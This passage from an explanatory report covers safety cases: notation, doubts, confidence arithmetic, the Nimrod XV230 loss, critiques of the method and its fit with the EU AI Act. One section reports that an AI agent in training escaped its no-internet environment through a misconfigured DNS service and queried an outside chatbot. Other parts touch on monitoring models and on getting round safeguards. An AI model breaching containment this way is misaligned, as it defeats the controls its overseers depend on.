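The content is almost the same, but people tend to use the notations differently. CAE puts an argument between each piece of evidence and its claim, so the author has to write down why the evidence supports the claim. GSN lets a solution attach directly to a goal, but it makes the assumptions easier to find. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument between them. The word "argument" also causes confusion because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, it means the link between a particular claim and its evidence in CAE, whereas GSN users apply it to the whole structure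 of claims.

### Doubts and how to close them

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. In the hiring company's case, an employer might publish figures from real use that show a gap of 5 points, which would contradict Claim 1. An engineer might find that the test set contained duplicates, which would weaken Evidence 1.1. Or someone might object to Argument 1.1 because the managers whose ratings define "qualified" could have marked women down.

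That last doubt is the most serious, because a larger test would not remove it. With 100,000 applications from each sex, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the company would still be comparing women with men whom biased managers had overrated. It would need evidence from a different source, such as scores from independent assessors who review a sample of applications without knowing the applicants' sex.

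The company can close a defeater with new evidence, by changing the software so that the doubt no longer applies, or by narrowing the claim, perhaps to jobs with an objective entry test. If none of these works, the author should leave the doubt in the document and explain why the case is good enough anyway, or concede that it isn't. Buhl and colleagues write that claims in a safety case are hardly ever certain and that further defeaters can override the reasons for them, so an author who lists no defeaters has probably not looked for any.

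A real case occurred at OpenAI in September 2026. The company trains its most capable models in an environment that is meant to have no internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an AI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September. It reached the internet through a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names with addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

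In a safety case, "models in training cannot reach the internet" would have been an ordinary supporting claim, and this event refuted it. Blocking the DNS route fixes the system but only partly repairs the argument, because a reader would still want to know why nobody had thought of DNS and how the company has looked for other routes.

### How sure to be of the whole

Suppose the claim about the gap at release depends on five assumptions: the test applications resemble customers' applications, the managers' ratings are fair, staff ran the test correctly, the company sells the version it tested, and employers follow the instructions. If the company is 95% sure of each assumption, and the assumptions are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. With twenty such assumptions, it would be about 36%. To be 95% sure that all five hold, the company would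 have to be about 99% sure of each.

(This 95% has nothing to do with the 95% confidence level of a statistical test. The test allows for chance in the choice of applications. It does not allow for the possibility that the company used the wrong applications.)

Independence is a strong assumption, because one careless data team could have spoiled the test set, the ratings and the test itself. If the five doubts always came true together, the probability that everything holds would be 95%, the same as for a single step. If no two of them ever came true together, it would be 100% − 5 × 5%, or 75%. So 77% is close to the pessimistic end of the possible range. For twenty steps, the same reasoning gives a range of 0% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use.

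Critics also dispute the multiplication. The product is the probability that every step holds, not the probability that the software is fair, since it could be fair even if staff botched the test. A second argument can also raise confidence. If two independent arguments each had a 77% chance of being sound, the chance that both were unsound would be only about 5%, though in practice both might depend on the same managers' ratings. And an author can raise the product from 77% to 81% without learning anything about the software, by merging two steps into one and assigning the merged step a 95% probability.

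Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence, but these still depend on someone's estimate for each step. Adler and Klaes quote a study that found "no plausible justification" for relying on any of the methods it examined when deciding which critical systems to deploy. That seems a sound warning against putting "77% safe" on the cover of a document, but a rough calculation is still useful. It shows that a reader who is fairly sure of each of twenty steps should not be fairly sure of the conclusion, and it shows which step most needs more evidence.

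### Recent proposals

Buhl and colleagues want AI developers to start writing and sharing safety cases now, while the method is still experimental, and to commit to using them in future release decisions. They want different people inside the company to write, review and stress-test each case. A developer can support its main claim by estimating the risk directly, comparing the system with another one, or following guidelines. For current models, they expect most developers to argue that the model is incapable of serious harm.

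On this view, a safety case differs from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which are general plans for handling risk across all of a company's models. A developer might show that a new model stays below every danger threshold in its framework. For a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. They also set out open questions about the method. The UK AI Security Institute, where they worked, makes the same case in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues that presents safety cases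 as a way to put a framework's plans into action. Feakins and colleagues credit Hilton's paper with discussing the development stage but find the discussion thin. They also object that the paper seems to treat arguments from a company's safety culture as relevant only to less capable systems, when such a culture arguably matters more as systems become more capable.

Both of these papers leave a lot to the safety case's author. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to supply standard parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five (such as comparative and causal arguments) and evidence into seven (including tests, expert opinion and data from use). The types can overlap, and an author picks those that fit and assembles them with a template. The paper also offers patterns for four problems that AI makes common: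 developers discover a model's abilities only by testing it, there may be no right answer to test against, the model keeps changing, and somebody has to decide how much risk is too much.

Two of these patterns would be useful to the hiring company. If it builds its software on another firm's language model, that firm may update the model without telling it, and the safety argument may no longer hold. The case therefore has to state which changes would invalidate it and how the company would find out about them. The other pattern is to compare the software with what it replaces. Nobody knows the correct ranking of 200 applicants, so the company might argue that its software is no worse than its recruiters were. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such a baseline has often never been formally assessed. This is a serious weakness in hiring, because the recruiters may have discriminated for years,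 and software that is no worse than they were could still discriminate.

### Who uses safety cases now

The strictest requirements for safety cases are still outside AI. Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys. Carmakers use safety cases widely for automated driving, and Adler and Klaes describe German research projects that involved most of the country's car industry and contributed test results to an overall safety argument.

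AI companies have more freedom because they wrote their own requirements. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds, and that it would do the same for some large-scale internal uses. Anthropic's safety policy also includes safety cases. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute use them to plan their work. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can work on in parallel, using both proofs and experiments.

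OpenAI has published the most detailed recent requirements. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but it calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

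*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure the guidelines set out. The safety case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company must activate a plan to pause the affected runs.

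The dissent report is the most useful part of this because it gives somebody the job of finding defeaters. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a more ambitious "risk case", which would accompany the safety case and argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. A dissent report is more modest because its author has to attack only the training team's argument.

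OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles risk from training to public release. A model must now pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will stop the training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI's safeguards change between stages, so a safety case would need different supporting claims at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on that training and on filters that block dangerous requests.

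Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so a lot depends on how freely they and their colleagues can disagree. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their account, but if they are right about the fear, staff may soften their criticism in the next dissent report.

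### What advocates find missing from the file

The hiring company has no equivalent procedure to follow under the AI Act. When advocates compare the technical file with a safety case, they find four things missing, though the Act comes closer on some than on others:

| What a safety case has | The nearest thing in the Act |
|---|---|
| A top claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use | A declaration that the system complies with the Act, and a stated intended purpose |
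| Reasons that link each piece of evidence to a claim | The rationale for key design choices, and why the metrics suit the system |
| A record of doubts and how the author dealt with them | Known limits and foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| A conclusion about total risk | A judgement under Article 9(5) that the overall residual risk is acceptable |

The advocates' complaint about the last of these needs some care, because Article 9(5) does require a judgement on the overall residual risk. However, the Act does not expressly require a record of how the provider got from the separate hazards to that judgement. The provider could have used the addition rule or asked the managers in a meeting whether anyone had concerns.

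The third row is the weakest point of the file. A provider has to disclose the limits of its software, but the list of contents does not require it to disclose the limits of its evidence, such as the doubt about managers' ratings. An honest company could leave that doubt out of a complete file because no heading covers it, and an official who has never worked in recruitment might not think of it either.

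This doesn't mean every provider should write a full safety case. Buhl and colleagues, writing about the most capable models, list conditions under which safety cases work better than specific rules. Some of these hold for hiring software, because experts cannot yet say which precautions are enough and the company knows far more about its product than any official does. Others probably don't, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, all with plenty of money, while hundreds of firms may sell recruitment tools, some with ten employees. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist can be faster and cheaper, and that extremely few people know both safety engineering and data science well. A page like the fragment above, with its main doubts written underneath, may be about as much as anyone could reasonably ask of a ten-person firm.

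## The view that safety cases give false assurance

Some safety engineers would not want the ten-person hiring firm to write even that one page. They worry that people who have to argue that their own product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. If the firm had to support the claim that its software treats women fairly, a tidy argument might convince its staff, their managers and an official even if the claim were false.

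The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for a document that argues a system is safe, and she objects to documents of this kind. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objections, starting with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a conclusion one has already reached.

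### Confirmation bias

A safety case can give false assurance even if nobody lies and every number in it is correct. Suppose a company's hiring software is unfair, and the company could measure "equally qualified" in five defensible ways, such as by managers' ratings, degrees or years of experience. If each measure has an independent 20% chance of making the software look fair, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. A company that tries the measures in turn until the software looks fair will therefore usually find a result to put in its safety case. Committing to one measure in advance would reduce its chance of misleading itself to 20%.

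Leveson thinks the bias can spread to the regulator. Andrew Rae summarises her view in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. In his summary, regulators who read a safety case adopt the mindset of the people who wrote it, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from the same bias "in spades".

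His question matters because her claim is a comparison. Another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), states the comparison in full, that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe if they judge an argument than if they tick off specific precautions. One contributor there doubted this, because he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators, and he saw no systematic bias in either setting. This is one engineer's impression, and he could share the bias he was looking for, but people who fill in checklists also want their products to pass, so they may be biased too.

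Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case untainted by confirmation bias. If he is right, telling authors to be objective won't help much. Any remedy would have to change who checks the case and how early work on it begins.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand, Afghanistan, after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is the main evidence cited by people who distrust safety cases.

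According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay and ignited on a hot-air duct. The maker had fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit, which kept the duct hot for longer, in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. The valve released fuel and the duct was hot, both as designed, but nobody had noticed how dangerous they were near each other.

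Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the company that British Aerospace had become, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team completed the third in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The manual lists several errors in the result:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
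|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and by 2006 about once a fortnight on operational aircraft |

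The last figure was far too low. If the rate applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required more than 3,400 Nimrods flying all 8,760 hours of the year. The fleet's mechanics could have said that leaks were common.

The unfinished work and most of the errors were plainly visible. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was marked as both, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable".

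Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But if a fleet flies *n* hours without a certain kind of accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, with 95% confidence. If a fleet had no fires of this kind in 300,000 hours, the true rate could still be one every 100,000 hours. Much of the Nimrod's record also dated from before the 1989 refuelling equipment and the heavier use of the late 1990s.

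At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave thought the ministry's effort to cut its logistics costs by 20% had distracted people from safety.

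In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the Nimrod safety case got its final approval during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in the work, and very few knew the safety case existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, people could read it in full at only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

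The three organisations were a weaker defence than they should have been, because all three started from the belief that the aircraft was safe, and two of them relied on the work of the third. If each had a 20% chance of missing a hazard like H73, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or under 1%. Since their mistakes were not independent, the chance was probably much nearer 20%.

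One can read the disaster as support for Leveson. The safety case may have been worse than useless, because its false statement about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have found the danger and saved the aircraft. The refuelling equipment had also been on the Nimrod for more than a decade before the safety case, and nobody had dealt with the danger. So the accident is good evidence that a bad safety case can reassure people, but weak evidence that they would have been more careful without one.

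### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave found twelve common faults in military safety cases. The documents were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and some of the consultants had never seen the aircraft they were writing about. Some safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check how the document had been produced rather than whether its contents were true.

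Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which came after he had recommended safety cases for oil platforms in response to Piper Alpha. One witness, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. He recommended that the ministry and the armed forces write the documents themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short document for its whole life, supported by a single risk register. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. Eight years later he called safety cases "invaluable", as long as people used them properly.

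The new name might not have helped much. He proposed to define a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to as low a level as reasonably practicable, and an author who has to confirm something is open to the same bias as before. The ministry kept the old name and definition anyway. Its bigger change was to create an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, lists this among the most significant results of the review.

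### What studies have found

There is no good evidence either way on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins concede this in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), even though they work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. They found very little serious research on whether the money and effort spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere.

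The main study, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA in 2017, drew on published papers and interviews. It identified seven claims about safety cases, for instance that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. But interviews can only show that engineers believe such claims, and few of the papers reported systematic tests. Habli and colleagues call accounts of big projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, "little more than detailed anecdotes".

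Researchers would struggle to measure whether safety cases prevent serious accidents, because such accidents are rare. Suppose an oil platform without a safety case has one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study comparing platforms with and without safety cases would need about 47,000 years of operation in each group ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 + 0.0005) / (0.001 − 0.0005)²). With 300 platforms in each group, this would take more than 150 years. Researchers could instead compare accident rates before and after a country introduces safety cases, but a country usually does so after a disaster, when it is also changing its equipment, training and inspectors.

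Researchers could much more easily study whether reviewers can spot a bad argument. A researcher could describe the same product in a safety case and in a compliance file, plant one flaw in each, and count how many reviewers find it. To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 65%, the researcher would need about 170 reviewers for each type of document. Habli and colleagues mention procedures for reviewing safety cases and a catalogue of common fallacies, but no experiment of this kind. The Nimrod case doesn't show whether reviewers can spot a bad argument either, because QinetiQ's reviewers never read the argument.

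Other parts of the method have the same problem. Graydon and Holloway (2017) point out in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that people who propose formulas for calculating confidence usually present an example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) adds that researchers know little about what safety experts think of the method.

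Habli and colleagues sketch a study directly relevant to the AI Act. Engineers would justify the same aircraft software in three ways: with a safety case, with a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and with the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would then compare how well the engineers understood the software's dangers and how many safety incidents it caused over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for conventional braking software but might prevent incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway. If they are right, hiring software is probably closer to the taxiing example, because engineers have less experience of how it goes wrong than they do with braking software. But nobody has run the study, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same work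 three times.

They also point out that most other safety methods have never been properly tested. The weak evidence for safety cases is therefore no reason to prefer a technical file, for which there is no evidence yet.

### Greenblatt and risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects safety cases to go wrong at AI companies too. His *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) proposes that companies publish risk reports instead. A risk report would collect the evidence on how likely the company is to cause a catastrophe now or in the near future, and discuss the biggest problems with its precautions.

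Greenblatt predicts that if outsiders focus on safety cases, developers will mostly write bad ones. Critics would then complain that a company had failed to demonstrate safety, but he doubts this would make anyone act. He also thinks employees would be less likely to look for evidence of risk.

Safety cases may encourage companies to understate risk. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model could help someone build a weapon, and wants to release it anyway, it can report both the estimate and the decision in a risk report without contradicting itself. In a safety case, it would have to argue that 5% is acceptable or find a reason to lower the figure, and lowering the figure might be easier.

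Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already do what Greenblatt wants, because they collect evidence about risks throughout development and build the safety case from it. This fairly describes the method at its best, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do. The Nimrod regulations also required people to identify and reduce hazards, but the ministry ended up with a tick-box exercise.

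The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt would let a developer include a safety case in its risk report, alongside a critique of it, and he wants developers to admit when they can no longer make a convincing safety case. Risk reports can also leave things out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that some risks are conspicuously missing from Anthropic's first risk report, which is 104 pages long. The commentary proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered" to explain each omission. Such a section would also improve a safety case or the hiring company's technical file.

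### Bowen and colleagues on when testing stops

In a 2025 paper, Dillon Bowen and colleagues call on AI companies to report safety test results from both before and after they add safeguards to a model. Their objection to safety cases, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, is based on a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard. On their reading, evaluations need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". A developer could then test the model only with its safeguards or only without them.

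The missing half can matter a lot. For example, a chatbot might give useful help with 60% of dangerous requests before the company adds safeguards, and with 2% afterwards. A reader needs the first figure to know how much harm the model could do if someone got round the safeguards, and the second to tell whether the safeguards work.

Bowen and colleagues treat safety cases as one-off documents, which Feakins and colleagues call a straw man. The ministry has detailed guidance on managing equipment throughout its life, and safety engineers have long complained about safety cases that are neglected after approval. Feakins and colleagues are right about the official method, but they admit that Bowen and colleagues may have based their view on the safety cases that AI researchers write, many of which do stop at release. A one-off safety case also does little to prevent a company from ending its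 testing early.

A developer can answer the objection by including both results. If it argues that safeguards make the chatbot safe, it needs the 60% result to show what the safeguards have to prevent and the 2% result to show how well they prevent it. It would then have to say when it will rerun the tests.

### The engineers' critique of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues themselves complain that most AI safety cases begin only once the model is finished. This complaint also undermines the usual reason for using safety cases in AI, which is the method's record in nuclear power and aviation. AI companies cannot claim that record if they adopt only the final argument and leave out the work that comes before it.

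The first gap is in the choice of hazards. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask how to treat a cause that can lead to both large and small harms. A model that pursues the wrong goal might give flattering but harmful advice to one user and cause a disaster elsewhere. It would be odd to count the wrong goal as a hazard only in the second case, and the smaller harms might have served as a warning.

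For each hazard, the developer should then take measures in much the same order as under Article 9(5), and record who accepts the remaining risk. For example, AI models learn about biological and chemical weapons from their training data, and Feakins and colleagues doubt that a developer can remove all of this knowledge. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add a further layer of safety training because the first will not always work, and then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

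This is sensible, but the decision to accept a risk needs reasons too. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a named "risk owner" might accept the risk that training on human feedback makes a model more likely to flatter its users, but they do not explain how the owner would decide that this was acceptable. The hiring company's register likewise marks a residual rating of 8 as "acceptable" without explaining why.

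Their proposal also requires a lot of work after release, because models and their uses keep changing. Lee and colleagues suggest software that updates the safety case after every test, outside bodies that validate it, and a registry where authorities can compare versions. Automatic updates would help keep safety cases from going out of date. But Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work mainly because writing them helps engineers understand their systems. If so, automating the updates could remove most of the benefit, even if the document stays current.

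### How advocates would guard against the bias

The independent review that advocates usually recommend can be independent in name only. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor deciding whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who gets a huge bonus if the approval comes on time and will fire anyone who refuses it. Koopman thinks it wise to assume that people will follow such incentives, whatever their intentions. The reviewer's pay and next job should therefore not depend on anyone who gains from the release. The reviewer also has to read the document, which QinetiQ's staff failed to do.

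Writing down defeaters would not have saved XV230 either, because BAE Systems had already recorded that hazard H73 was open. The approval process lacked a rule that an open catastrophic hazard blocks approval until somebody resolves it or a senior person accepts it in writing. Such a rule might prevent the hiring company from releasing the software while the doubt about managers' ratings remains unanswered.

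A second person can also argue that the system is dangerous, as in OpenAI's dissent reports. This directly answers Leveson's complaint, because that person succeeds by finding what the first author missed. The approach works less well if both people rely on the same data. A critic who had read only BAE Systems' reports would still have believed that the bay had a fire suppression system.

Starting a safety case at the design stage may help most. It doesn't remove the wish to reach a favourable conclusion, but an unfavourable one is easier to accept when mistakes are cheapest to correct. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, warned in 2008 about "apologetic" safety cases, whose authors start once the design is final and explain away its problems because a redesign would cost too much. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service, so acknowledging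 the danger from the duct could have meant expensive changes to a fleet in heavy use over Afghanistan.

### Whether a compliance file is safer

The AI Act does protect against one form of the bias. The hiring company has to fix its metrics before the test, so it should not try five measures of qualification and report the best one. An outsider can't easily tell whether the company ran an informal test first, but the rule is still better than nothing. Article 9 also begins with what could go wrong, as Leveson would want. And a file of descriptions may be less persuasive than a well-written argument, so an official might stay more alert when reading it.

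The technical file can fail in most of the other ways a safety case can. The company could hire consultants who have never used the software, copy the text from its last product and rate every risk "acceptable". The people who rated hazard H73 "Tolerable" were wrong, and an Article 9 risk register consists largely of such ratings. Haddon-Cave complained that people wrote safety cases only for compliance, which is the whole purpose of the technical file. Audits can fail too, as when the PIP auditors checked a quality system without noticing what was in the implants.

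Standards can introduce their own bias. The sceptic on the engineers' mailing list cited an international standard that lets a company reuse old software if it counts as "proven in use". He considered the requirements for this weak, and a company that meets them may become overconfident in its software.

Mistakes may also be harder to find in a compliance file than in a safety case, because standards tend to leave the reasoning implicit. In *Safety Cases for Certification*, Rushby gives the example of a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. A high score might mean that the tests are good or that the requirements behind them are good, and the standard does not specify which.

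The statement that the Nimrod's duct was hot only while the engines started was false, but it was plain enough that an engineer at the base could have corrected it. The hiring company's recruiters could likewise correct a claim that employers read every application, but Article 9 does not require the company to show them the claim.

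## Writing the argument over the Act's requirements

A company may be able to combine the two documents. Several groups of engineers want to keep the AI Act's requirements and write an argument over them, so that each requirement becomes a claim or a piece of evidence in a safety case. The company would do most of the work only once, and an official could look up why a test result matters.

The value of writing out the argument depends on how much of it is already in the technical file. If a competent reader could reconstruct it from the nine points of Annex IV, writing it out would only save that reader time. But if some of the reasons are known only to the engineers, or were never worked out, an official cannot recover them from the file.

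### From ExamAI to the "missing link"

ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, considered the question while the Act was still a draft. In their 2022 account of the project's workshops, Adler and Klaes note that the draft did not mention assurance cases. They say they can only speculate about why, but one reason may be that simply requiring companies to write one would have been too vague. They suggest that the regulation could set out the first few steps of the argument and make the resulting claims legal requirements, leaving companies to argue the rest.

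They also point out that the draft rested on an unwritten argument. The draft sorted AI systems into risk classes and attached measures to each class, which makes sense only if the measures work and companies could not reduce risk more by putting the same effort elsewhere.

Adler and Klaes sketch possible opening steps for a machine that contains a learned model. The manufacturer first argues that ordinary software could hardly do the model's job, and that the rest of the machine limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. It then claims that the model is sufficiently safe because the manufacturer has made critical failures as improbable as is reasonably practicable, and because the remaining probability meets a target figure. Evidence for the first reason comes largely from how the team built and analysed the model, and evidence for the second comes largely from tests.

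Article 9 of the final Act has rough counterparts to both grounds: the duties to reduce risk through design and to test against preset thresholds. Together, the grounds support the claim that the model is safe enough. The Act may have no counterpart to that claim if Article 9(5) requires only that somebody has judged the model safe enough.

The workshop participants, who included people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, pointed out that nobody had criteria to ensure that two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case. One existing framework, from the British self-driving organisation Zenzic, sets out how to assess a safety case but not when to accept it. Companies also worried about trade secrets, since a supplier, a manufacturer and an operator would have to build one argument together. A supplier could keep the internal workings of its part secret, but this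 would also hide them from outsiders who might spot a mistake. ExamAI therefore recommended trying the method first in experimental settings, such as the regulatory sandboxes proposed in the draft Act, with financial support for those who took part.

In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) find no assurance arguments in the final AI Act or the Machinery Regulation. (Homologation is the official approval of a type of product.) They match the duties in both laws with the parts of an "efficient" assurance argument, which an assessor can check without testing the whole system again. The argument takes its hazards and measures from the AI Act's Article 9 process. Precise claims, with their assumptions, state what the system is for and what it cannot do. Monitoring after sale, which the Act requires, shows whether the claims still hold.

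Their example of monitoring uses a component that detects people near a machine. The manufacturer could count the consecutive video frames in which the component misses a person who is present, and treat five in a row as proof that a claim in the argument has failed. An ordinary performance figure, such as the share of people detected, might stay high even when this happens.

They show that a company with a good assurance argument would already have much of what the Act requires, including a risk management system. But a company with a risk management system and a complete file doesn't necessarily have an assurance argument. They also expect small companies to struggle with the cost of the tools and monitoring.

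Locherer and colleagues published their paper on 15 July 2026, shortly before the Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the Act. The Commission could still mention assurance arguments when it adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

### When the top claim is a legal requirement

The research institute Fraunhofer IKS in Munich has gone further by diagramming some of the arguments. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Kelly, Zafar and colleagues (2024) translate the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into quality attributes, such as robustness or fairness, that engineers can refine into something measurable. Building on this, Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, derive risk identification, testability and value alignment from Article 9, and documentability and traceability from Article 11. They then draw Goal Structuring Notation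 (GSN) diagrams for three systems, with one attribute at the top of each.

One of the systems parks a car by itself and reads traffic signs on the way. The diagram is for the company that fits a sign-recognition component into the parking system. The company assumes that the component can log what it does and comes with proper documentation. In return, it guarantees that the parking system uses those logs and that the documentation explains how the component works with the rest of the system. Each guarantee becomes a goal with evidence under it.

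The diagram's top goal is that the company satisfies the traceability attribute. The argument may well be sound, but its conclusion is not about safety. A car could misread a sign, park across the exit of a fire station, and still keep an excellent log of what it did. Traceability could support a safety claim, for instance that engineers would find and correct such faults quickly, but the diagram contains no such claim.

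Their diagram for a factory robot comes closer to addressing an outcome. The robot inspects parts and must stop when a person enters its area, so if its detector worked less well for some people, the robot could injure them. The developer guarantees that the detector's output is not biased towards any protected attribute, assuming that the training data match the people at the site and cover the lighting there for each group. A real detector would be quite likely to fail on these points. Somebody, presumably the data supplier, therefore has to guarantee what the developer assumes, and the contracts at least make it clear whom to ask.

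Matsuno has also applied GSN to the law, in *A GSN-based requirement analysis of the EU AI regulation*, a conference paper that Lee and colleagues cite. If someone drawing such a diagram puts "the system meets Articles 9 to 15" at the top and breaks it down faithfully, they will produce a well-organised argument for compliance. To make it a safety case, they have to add a claim about harm above that one and a reason why meeting the articles keeps the harm from this particular system tolerable. Defenders of the compliance file would say that the legislature is responsible for providing that reason.

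### Sixty-six checks

The most detailed attempt to turn the Act into things an assessor can do comes from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, group the duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, split these into 48 sub-requirements and attach 66 checks. Each check is either a control, which looks at procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test of how the system behaves. Adding up their tables gives 53 controls and 13 tests:

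| Requirement | Sub-requirements | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 8 | 1 |
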